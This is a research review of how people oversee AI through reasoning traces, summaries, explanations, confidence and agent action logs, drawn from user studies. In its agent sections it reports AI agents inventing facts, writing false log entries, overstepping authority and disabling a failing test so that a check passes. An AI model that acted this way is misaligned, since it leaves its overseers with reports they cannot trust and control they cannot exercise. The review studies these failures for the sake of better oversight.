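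Besides being long, traces can be hard to follow. Nine experienced users told Chen and colleagues that long traces were repetitive and jumped between ideas, and several could not follow a conclusion back to its premises. Long traces also contain mistakes that the model later corrects. In one subtraction problem with 97 steps, the model failed to reduce a digit after borrowing from it, identified a later value as impossible, and went back several times to adjust other digits. A reader who finds an error must also check whether it affected the answer.

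Some errors develop over many sentences. DeepSeek-R1 was asked how many times a baseball player batted in 1977. Early in its trace, it gave statistics with caveats such as "but I'm not sure". Later it repeated them without these caveats, although it had found no new evidence, and based its answer on them. Someone who read only the last part would have seen a confident statement.

Software can narrow the search for errors. Chen and colleagues built ReasonDiag, which splits a trace into sentences and identifies which sentences depend on others. It searches the web for evidence about factual claims and uses a logic program to test whether conclusions follow from their premises. In the 13 traces, it flagged an average of 80% of the wrong sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. At those rates, it would flag about 26 sentences in a trace with ten errors, and eight of those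 would be wrong. GPT-5 with a simple yes-or-no prompt found fewer of the errors (66%), but a larger share of the sentences it flagged were wrong (43%).

Many of the false flags came from a single misjudgement that spread to later sentences. In one trace, ReasonDiag rejected a true statement about sums of consecutive integers because it found a web page about a related but different claim. It then flagged a run of 18 sentences that depended on the statement. An operator who noticed the connection could clear them all by checking the first one.

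Sixteen people who tried the tool rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps, but this doesn't establish how many errors they would have found with the plain trace. *ReTrace* (2025) compared visual layouts with the raw text. Readers summarised the model's strategy better with two of the layouts, with a median score of 1.5 against 1.0 on a three-point scale. One reader described the raw trace as a book without chapters. This is evidence that structure helps people understand a long trace, though summarising a strategy is a different task from finding a mistake. Lim and colleagues' finding that plain text worked best may therefore not hold for long traces, where readers first need to find their way around.

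Missing steps are another problem, which the planted errors did not cover. If the refund assistant never compares the delivery date with the policy, every sentence in its trace may still be true. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted omissions, contradictions and invented details in reasoning about 400 moral scenarios with pictures. Models checking the reasoning caught contradictions and invented details with high accuracy but omissions far less reliably, and the study describes the same pattern in people. To notice an omission, an operator needs her own list of what the assistant should have considered.

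### What users are actually shown

Many operators never see a full trace. In March 2026, Chen and colleagues surveyed seven developers' own apps and their APIs, the connections through which other companies' software uses a model. The table gives their findings, except for the entry on Anthropic's API, which follows the company's later documentation.

| Developer | In its own app | Through its API |
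|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summary | Summary |
| Google | Summary | Summary |
| Anthropic | Summary | Summary or nothing |
| xAI | Summary | Nothing |
| DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral | Full trace | Full trace |

The survey listed Anthropic's API as returning the raw reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's guide for developers as it stood in November 2026, states that no setting does this. A developer can request a summary, which a different model writes. Recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, return no reasoning text by default, so software built on them shows none unless its developer changes the setting. The customer pays for the full reasoning either way. Anthropic says it withholds the raw text to prevent misuse, and several models may refuse to reproduce their reasoning in the answer if asked.

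OpenAI likewise does not return the reasoning text of the models it hosts. But in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, it asks those who host its gpt-oss models, which it releases for others to run, to return the raw trace unless a request excludes it. A shop that wants its operators to see complete traces can therefore get them if it chooses a model whose raw trace is available.

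A summary of a model's reasoning is useful because it is short enough to read. In the experiment for *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), the researchers found the raw reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro too long for participants, so they had a second model condense it into three reasons. The second model wrote these in the first person, as if working things out at that moment, which makes the summary look like a record of thinking even though it was written afterwards.

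Developers' summaries have a similar weakness. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but an operator can't verify this without the original. The only comparison with measurements, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), found that Claude's hidden traces were about five times as long as the summaries, and that a summary could describe the model checking an answer it had already stated as if it were deriving the answer independently.

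That order matters to an operator who wants to know how the model reached its answer, and so do the abandoned attempts and expressions of doubt that a summary is likely to drop. A summary of the baseball trace could easily have left out "but I'm not sure". With only a summary, the operator also can't repeat the test by Levy and colleagues, which requires deleting sentences from the full trace and letting the model continue.

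She loses less if she only wants to check the argument. She can find the error as quickly from a summary of the refund decision that mentions the 60-day policy as from the full trace. If the summarising model omits or misstates the policy, she may miss the error or blame the assistant for a mistake it didn't make. The shop can reduce this risk by having the assistant include the delivery date, the policy it used and the number of days in its answer. The operator can then check those three items against the shop's records, whatever the hidden trace contains.

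## Do explanations and stated uncertainty help people reject wrong advice?

The operator can block the refund if she finds the wrong policy in the assistant's answer. More often she finds no obvious error and has to decide from the displayed reasons whether to trust the answer. In most of the experiments below, written explanations made people follow an AI's advice more often, including when it was wrong. The best evidence that explanations help comes from tasks where they made the answer quick to check.

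### Agreement, accuracy and errors caught

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Suppose the refund assistant proposes 100 refunds, 80 of them correct and 20 wrong. One group of operators sees only the proposals, and another also sees the assistant's reasons.

| Invented results | Proposals only | Proposals with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sound refunds approved | 68 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
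| Unsound refunds blocked | 12 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Decisions that agree with the assistant | 76 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| Right decisions | 80 of 100 | 83 of 100 |

The operators who see reasons agree with the assistant more often and make more right decisions, but they catch 7 errors instead of 12. Because the assistant is usually right, almost anything that makes people agree with it more often also makes them more accurate on average. But the shop employs an operator to stop the 20 unsound refunds, and the reasons made operators worse at stopping them. An experiment on oversight therefore has to report results for right and wrong advice separately.

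### From unmanned vehicles to mazes

Early results were encouraging. In 2016, Mercado and colleagues tested the US Army Research Laboratory's three-level transparency model on people who directed several unmanned vehicles. An agent recommended two plans for each mission, and its top choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because it had not considered outside information, such as the commander's intent. The operators performed better when the display showed the agent's reasoning along with its plan, and better still when it also showed projected outcomes. Their workload and response times did not increase. The operators had the outside information, so seeing the agent's reasons may have helped them notice what was missing.

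In 2021, Bansal and colleagues studied people working with an AI about as accurate as they were, on tasks that included judging whether a product review was positive. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI did alone, but explanations did not increase this benefit. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right.

In five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation was easy to check. A person who would need minutes to solve a maze can follow a highlighted path in seconds and see whether it runs into a wall.

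Based on such findings, Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. A path drawn through a maze does this, but highlighted words in a review don't, because the reader still has to judge the review. They think most real tasks are more like the review than the maze, which would explain why explanations so often fail to help.

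An explanation can be verifiable without being faithful, as with the 60-day limit in the refund trace. "The customer seems to be acting in good faith" might be faithful and still give the operator nothing to check.

### Reasons written to persuade

Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, and developers can choose how forceful to make it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether such arguments and their forcefulness affect people's decisions. The 320 participants used a short table of facts about a person to judge either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive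 style.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although the researchers had predicted that it would fall as the explanations became more persuasive. But people followed GPT-4o more often when they saw its prediction with a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. This increase was less certain for persuasive explanations and seemed to taper off for the extreme ones, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

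Accuracy did not rise, even though people followed a usually correct AI more often. A later, unplanned analysis suggests why. People's reliance rose at least as much on wrong predictions as on right ones. If reliance rises by 5 percentage points on both, and the AI is right 70% of the time, accuracy rises by only 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. If reliance rises more on wrong predictions, the gain shrinks and can disappear.

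These participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, so they could discover when to distrust the AI. A refund operator may never hear about the unsound refunds she approved.

### Laypeople and doctors

A study that appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 compared people with and without medical training. In its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu, Hu and colleagues report on 623 laypeople who each looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether they showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or an ordinary mole. The AI was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two. Each participant judged every photograph both with and without the AI's help, and saw one of four kinds of assistance:

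| Assistance | Change in accuracy, AI right | Change in accuracy, AI wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and the AI's confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Prediction and heat map of the image | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations led to the highest accuracy overall but the lowest when the AI was wrong. Compared with the bare prediction, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the explanations would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. They would make people worse at detecting the AI's errors however often it was right.

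A separate image classifier made the predictions, and GPT-4V, a model that can read images, wrote explanations to support whatever answer the classifier gave. In one example, the classifier mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation matched the mole's features to signs of cancer, including an asymmetrical shape. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely invented signs. More often, they cited features that were ambiguous or only partly visible, which a layperson could not judge. The researchers also caution that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone.

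In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the disease in each photograph. Without AI their accuracy was 11.5%, and with AI it rose by 21.5 percentage points. The bare prediction appeared to help most (25.8 points) and the written explanation least (17.7), though this difference could be due to chance. Wrong predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, which the researchers interpret as resilience.

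The task makes resilience hard to measure. Physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose, so a physician could replace her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one without changing her score. Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students and found more of them deferential. But they counted people as deferential if they misdiagnosed every case that the AI misdiagnosed, and someone who ignored the AI and guessed badly could also meet that criterion.

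The physicians' confidence is better evidence that expertise helps. With written explanations, their confidence correlated with their accuracy at 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI, and the benefit held even when the AI was wrong. Among laypeople, the explanations weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes Xu's reason for the contrast, which is that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and tests the AI's explanation against it, while a layperson uses the explanation to form an opinion.

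This suggests asking people for their own judgement before they see the AI's. When physicians saw the AI's suggestion and written explanation first, the share who deferred to the AI was 19 percentage points higher. However, final accuracy was about the same in either order. A shop that wanted its operators to decide first would also have to pay for the extra time, so it might ask for this only on large refunds.

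### Lists, steps and heat maps

The layout of an explanation can matter as much as its presence. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone, and the other three received advice from GPT-4, each in a different format.

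| Format of the advice | GPT-4's diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Followed wrong advice with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Of the three gains, only the one for step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues credit the format with helping radiologists spot errors in the advice, but the last column shows that radiologists followed wrong advice as often with it as with a bare diagnosis. The step-by-step format also gave them better advice to begin with. Its advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats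 had been right or all three wrong. GPT-4 was wrong in just four of the step-by-step cases, so the experiment provides little evidence about error detection.

The figure for the list of five is more striking. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete and discourages people from thinking of diagnoses that aren't on it. A refund tool that listed five possible grounds for a decision might similarly discourage its operator from asking whether any of them applied.

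In this experiment, GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any group of radiologists, including those who saw its advice. On these cases, accepting the advice was therefore more accurate than having a radiologist review it. The radiologists worked from brief descriptions and one or two images, so this may not hold in a hospital.

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students, who each assessed 80 chest X-rays. An AI that was right 70% of the time suggested one finding per image. Each participant saw 20 suggestions with no explanation, 20 with a written explanation, 20 with a heat map, and 20 with both. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between these four conditions. When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with written explanations than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both.

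The participants' opinions were the opposite. On average, they ranked the written explanations best and the heat maps worst. They also judged the AI with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although the same classifier made all the predictions.

Correct details in an explanation did not protect people from wrong advice either. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct. When the AI's finding was wrong but the written explanation was comparatively accurate, people were about 10% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. An explanation can describe a real shadow on a lung and still attribute it to the wrong disease. Verifiability therefore helps only when checking the details shows whether the conclusion is correct.

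### Sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment by Kim and colleagues in which 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources, which give readers something outside the model's text to check, reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones, the pattern an overseer needs.

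The researchers expect no such benefit if the sources are junk or the links are broken. Even a genuine link to last winter's holiday policy would mislead the refund operator unless she noticed the date. The link should therefore lead to the current policy, which ordinary software can supply without asking the model which policy it used.

People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. A reader can't tell from a contradiction alone which statement is false, but she has a reason to check. A developer who edits explanations to read more smoothly could remove this clue without making any answer more accurate. An operator can look for similar clues by asking the same question several times.

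### Measuring a model's confidence

An interface can also warn the operator directly by showing how confident the model is. Software can calculate this confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to possible words, if the developer releases the necessary data. According to *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026), this method does not work for closed commercial models such as ChatGPT, so researchers increasingly ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers.

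Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Suppose the refund assistant makes 100 decisions:

| Stated confidence | Decisions | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 54 (90%) | 5 points |
| 70% | 40 | 24 (60%) | 10 points |

A common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which averages the gaps and gives each group of decisions a weight equal to its share of the total:

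$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right| = 0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.07$$

Here b is a group of decisions with the same stated confidence, n_b is the number of decisions in that group, and N is the total number of decisions. The assistant is overconfident in both groups, by an average of 7 percentage points.

Its warnings are still useful. An operator with time to check 40 decisions would choose the ones marked 70% and find 16 of the 22 errors. Suppose another assistant also gets 78 decisions right but states 78% confidence every time. Its calibration error is zero, but she would have no basis for choosing which decisions to check, and checking 40 at random would find about nine errors. Stated confidence can help her choose only if it is lower on wrong answers than on right ones.

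Recent medical results show this weakness in real models. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) asked three models to diagnose photographs and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. With perfect calibration, the models would agree with the dermatologists in 80% of the cases they rated 4. None of the three was well calibrated. Across 318 cases, each model's ratings averaged between 4.1 and 4.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5, and barely differed between cases the dermatologists found easy and those they found hard. A clinic that sent only low-confidence cases to a doctor would therefore miss many that needed one, and the researchers advise against using the ratings this way. These results cover only one task, diagnosis from patients' own photographs, so a shop would have to measure its assistant's calibration on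 its own refunds.

### What "I'm not sure" does to the reader

In 2024, Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions and gave some of the participants help from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and answered more accurately. An exploratory analysis suggested that they relied less on wrong answers, although some overreliance remained. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

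These results show that hedging can help people reject wrong advice, but the benefit depends on which answers the model hedges. If the refund assistant wrote "I'm not sure" equally often on sound and unsound refunds, the operator would tend to block more of both. If it hedged on every refund, she would probably stop noticing. The constant confidence ratings in the skin study suggest that a model may be unable to identify which answers need a hedge.

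Marusich and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which people made better decisions when they saw information about a prediction's uncertainty than when they saw the prediction alone. They also cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, in which people who read a language model's explanation tended to overestimate its accuracy. An operator who sees both a low confidence figure and a fluent argument for the answer may therefore receive conflicting signals.

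Disclaimers that stay on the screen are a simpler option because they don't require a model to detect its own errors. Marusich and colleagues report that Bo and colleagues found in 2025 that such disclaimers tended to improve appropriate reliance. Other measures also reduced overreliance but made people slower. However, a fixed disclaimer doesn't show the operator which of today's refunds to check.

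### How much could an explanation have helped?

An explanation may fail because people use it badly or because it contains nothing useful to them. To tell which is the case, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose treating an explanation as information for a particular decision and scoring the decision by its results. They then compare the improvement people achieve with the best improvement possible.

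In the invented refund table, let each right decision score 1 and each wrong one 0. Someone who knew only that 80% of proposals are sound would approve them all and average 0.80. Suppose an ideal reader who made perfect use of the order records and the policy could reach 0.98. The potential value of helping people read those records is the difference:

$$\Delta = R_X - R_\varnothing = 0.98 - 0.80 = 0.18$$

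R_X is the ideal reader's average score with all the available information X, and R_∅ is the best average score without looking at any case. The value people actually got from the explanations is the difference between the two groups of operators:

$$\Delta_{\text{behavioural}} = B_{\text{with}} - B_{\text{without}} = 0.83 - 0.80 = 0.03$$

B is a group's average score. The operators achieved 3 of the 18 points available. Before running the experiment, the shop could also estimate how much of the information in the records its operators missed without explanations. If they already used nearly all of it, no explanation could help them much.

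Whether the explanations help depends on how the shop weighs mistakes. Suppose paying an unsound refund counts three times as much as blocking a sound one. Without reasons, the operators block 12 sound refunds and pay 8 unsound ones, for a score of 12 + 3 × 8 = 36. With reasons, they block 4 and pay 13, for a score of 4 + 3 × 13 = 43. Under this weighting, the explanations make the operators' decisions worse even though they raise accuracy.

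Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation calculated from the input and the model's output gives no new information to an ideal reader who already has both. When readers have both, the explanation can help only those who are less than ideal, by drawing their attention to something they missed, such as by highlighting a delivery date for an operator in a hurry.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews, a task they did poorly without explanations. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing them similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap, so much of the benefit may not have come from the content of the explanations.

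In the other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. According to the analysis, the explanations contained almost nothing useful that people had not already taken from the reviews, so the researchers could have predicted that the explanations would not help before recruiting anyone to read them.

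People can also miss information that an explanation contains. In a simulated audit, Qwen3-14B played the human and judged whether another model's training data had included toxic comments. It saw labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that reads activations. Three labels contained nearly all the information an ideal reader could use, but they raised Qwen's accuracy by only 2 points, and five labels raised it by 4. Here, training the reader may help more than adding labels. The simulation did not test whether people would make the same mistakes as Qwen.

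Guo and colleagues disagree with Fok and Weld that an explanation must let people verify the answer. A note that the assistant is often wrong about gift orders doesn't let the operator verify any single refund, but it could lead them to check gift orders more carefully. Fok and Weld's account still fits the maze and the cited sources well, and it is easier to apply when designing a screen. The shop could first watch its operators work without any explanations and record which unsound refunds they miss, then use that record to choose between a link to the returns page, a note about gift orders and a paragraph of reasons.

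## Can operators check an agent's work from a record of its actions?

When an agent has worked through dozens of steps, the operator can check its action trace as well as its answer and reasons. Even with this trace, people in the experiments so far accepted many wrong results. Better displays saved them time but did not clearly help them catch more errors.

### What an agent interface shows

Magentic-UI is an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, with an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe how it keeps a person involved. Suppose a user wants to know how much her family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. There are two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, and they would go four times a year. The screen offers her six kinds of information:

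- **Plan:** a list of steps in plain English, for instance finding the ticket prices and then calculating the saving. She can edit the plan, and the agent starts only when she accepts it.
- **Action descriptions:** a line of text for each thing the agent does, such as opening a page or clicking a button.
- **Summaries:** a short account of each finished step, which hides the individual actions until she opens it, and a final answer at the end.
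- **Live view:** the browser the agent is using, which she can take over at any moment.
- **Screenshots:** pictures of the browser taken along the way, which she can open from the action descriptions.
- **Approval requests:** a question before the agent does something that may be hard to undo.

The approval system relies on developers to mark each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button might place an order or just open a menu, so a language model decides whether to ask. These requests can prevent an unwanted purchase, but they don't stop an agent from making up a ticket price it can't find, because making up a price isn't irreversible and so doesn't trigger a request.

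### The guessed ticket price

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who already knew such agents. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could use every feature. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts to put a pizza in a shopping cart, 5 of 10 to collect tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 to answer an aquarium question.

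The most common fault in the aquarium task, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. If the estimate is $5 too high for one child, the calculated saving over four visits is $20 too high.

The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Visitors to the aquarium's website have to tick a box to claim residency, and the agent left it unticked. At the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the user was a resident. Someone who had seen both runs might predict that the agent follows whatever path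 a website makes easiest, but the record of one run gives little basis for that prediction.

An action trace does not record actions the agent failed to take, such as ticking a box. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent had not scrolled down to the appetisers section, although its heading was visible on the screen.

Log entries written by a model can also be false. In the one failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart held only two. The participant read the log and believed it.

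Participants found the record long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final result, or opened the details only when something in the result seemed odd. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

### Flowchart, citations or specification

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct. They could always open the full trace as well.

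- **Flowchart:** boxes and arrows show the agent's main actions in order.
- **Citation:** a short text justifies the answer, and clicking an underlined phrase opens the screenshot behind it.
- **Specification:** a checklist shows the requirements a correct answer must meet, followed by the assumptions the agent made. For a museum membership, one assumption was that the family would bring no guests.

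Each participant judged three answers with each display, two wrong and one right.

| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

At these rates, an operator reviewing 20 wrong outputs would misjudge about 12 with the flowchart (20 × 0.61) and about 7 with the specification (20 × 0.35).

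That comparison may overstate the specification's advantage, because each display was tested on different tasks. With only two wrong answers per display, one unusually obvious error could account for much of the gap. Participants also spent over two minutes longer on each answer with the specification, and consulted the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation display. Some of the extra accuracy may therefore have come from more careful checking. Participants could also answer that they had too little information to decide, which counted as correct for some tasks.

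### Why a sensible plan hides a wrong step

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But an agent can make mistakes in carrying out a correct plan. The correct way to answer the aquarium question is to multiply the day price by four and compare the result with the price of the passes, but the agent can follow these steps using a price it has invented. A flowchart then shows a sound method, with the invented price inside one of its boxes.

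Looking at the process did help when the plan was missing a step. One participant rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children, a check the task required. Operators can therefore judge fairly well from a process view whether the agent attempted the right task, but they can't reliably tell whether each step succeeded.

Visible evidence could mislead people too. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed support for every criterion they could think of. Others did not open all the screenshots when several supported the same claim.

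Hiding the process also caused problems. Some participants felt lost with the specification because they couldn't tell how its items fitted together. One participant using the citation display found it hard to see which step came first, and so to tell which later results an early error had affected.

The specification also repeated false claims from the trace. The researchers wrote all three displays by hand and followed the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, they ticked that requirement as met.

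### A checklist linked to the trace

The third study tested an interface that combined these ideas. It showed the requirements and assumptions next to the full trace, and clicking on one highlighted the matching text and screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if the evidence contradicted it, or a yellow question mark if its status was unknown. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

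Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4\,df - 1}\right) \times \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}}}{s}$$

The two x̄ terms are the averages with the new and the old interface, and s is the typical spread of individual results around them. The first factor is a standard correction for small samples, in which df is the number of results minus two. When participants found an error, they took 229.6 seconds on average with the new interface and 270.8 with the old. The spread was about 61.7 seconds and the correction was 0.968, so g = 0.968 × (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 = −0.65. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

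| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to judge, when participants found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgements, all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence from 1 to 7, when they missed the error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Accuracy rose from 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the ordinary trace to 37 with the new interface. The published averages imply that both extra correct judgements concerned answers that were right. In this sample, the new interface did not help participants catch more errors. They identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers with it, the same number as with the ordinary trace.

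The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, participants were more confident in the right answers they accepted (5.05) than in the wrong ones (3.64). With the new interface, they were about equally confident in both (4.71 for right answers and 4.82 for wrong ones). An operator who double-checks the cases she feels unsure about could no longer rely mainly on that feeling to find errors. The researchers suspect that the prominent green ticks contributed, since some of them were wrong.

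Twelve participants are too few to settle any of these questions. The intervals in the table show the effects that fit the data reasonably well. They range from a very large saving to a slight loss for time, and from a harmful effect to a large benefit for accuracy. Only the interval for confidence excludes zero, and only just. Even that may be too optimistic, because the calculation treats two answers from the same person as if they came from different people.

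By a rough calculation, with 24 wrong answers per display, the detection rates would have had to differ by about 28 percentage points, or seven errors, to stand out clearly from chance. The study could easily have missed a real gain of three or four errors. Many participants also redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the two conditions. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday use.

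### Opening the evidence

A user can also check the pages an agent visited instead of relying on its description of them. Ordinary source links are often inadequate for this, because they open a page without the agent's search terms and filters. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a tool that reopens the important pages as the agent saw them and highlights the relevant parts. In one example, a user asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit and sees that the agent searched in nearby Highland Park. She can correct the location there without losing the other filters.

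The researchers first examined 96 recorded runs to measure how much of a trace a checker needs. The agents averaged 12.3 steps and 5.2 page visits, but a checker needed only 3.1 of the steps and 2.2 of the visits. HANSEL uses a language model to pick out those steps and visits.

Fourteen people then checked eight answers each, half of them wrong, and had to submit the correct answer. They used HANSEL for four and an interface with ordinary links for the other four, and could see the list of steps in both. When they got the answer right, they took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 without it. The evidence for this saving is much stronger than for the one in the Microsoft study. They answered 46 of 56 tasks correctly with HANSEL and 42 without it. When the agent had been wrong, they submitted the correct answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it, a difference too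 small to show that the tool helps people catch errors.

HANSEL creates its evidence automatically, unlike the displays in the Microsoft studies, and this introduces errors. It found 86% of the pages that human annotators considered necessary. About 16% of its highlighted passages were invalid, in some cases because the model had treated its own reasoning as text on the page. To keep the display short, the tool also leaves out blocked pages and abandoned attempts. In the aquarium task, a failed search for the youth price could have been the best sign that the agent had guessed the price.

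### Watching an agent on manipulative pages

The operators in these experiments judged finished work. Watching the agent as it acts might let them step in earlier. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using websites with dark patterns. These are designs that push visitors into choices they didn't intend, such as a pre-ticked box that shares personal data or a misleading demand to register.

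Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, on eight others. In the simulated supervision, participants watched a recording with the agent's text on one side and its actions on the other, and could pause the recording or skip the task.

Supervision raised the rate of avoiding the manipulation for 10 of the 16 patterns, left it unchanged for four and lowered it for two. (The paper's text gives 14 improvements, but its results table shows 10.) Avoidance rose from 33% to 80% for pre-ticked boxes but fell from 40% to 25% for forced registration. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so the individual percentages are imprecise.

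The improvement came mostly from caution. Participants often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and this counted as avoiding the manipulation even if they hadn't spotted it. They noticed manipulation less often when supervising the agent, reporting no awareness of it in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling, because participants looked at whatever the agent was using and ignored the rest of the page. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one said. Eight participants described switching back and forth between the two panels, and 13 had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

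The results also show a limit of approval requests, which let a person prevent a mistake but don't point out the trick she needs to notice. In an earlier test without supervisors, Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 patterns and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. Supervisors later did worst on those five, with avoidance rates between 25% and 82%. People working alone had also struggled with them.

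### Which failures people expect to notice

The failures in these experiments were ones that researchers had selected. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected failures from users instead. They searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user had not expected. A language model identified 6,623 such cases in 4,367 posts. The researchers sorted the failures into 23 categories, which form seven groups:

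| Group | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | The agent keeps running long after progress has stopped |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | It departs from a plan the user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | It reports an action it never took |
| Limits of its authority | 15.7% | It takes a consequential step without asking |
| Social norms | 6.8% | It sounds more certain than it should |
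| Exposure of information | 2.5% | It reveals customers' names and bookings |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | It disables a failing test so that the check passes |

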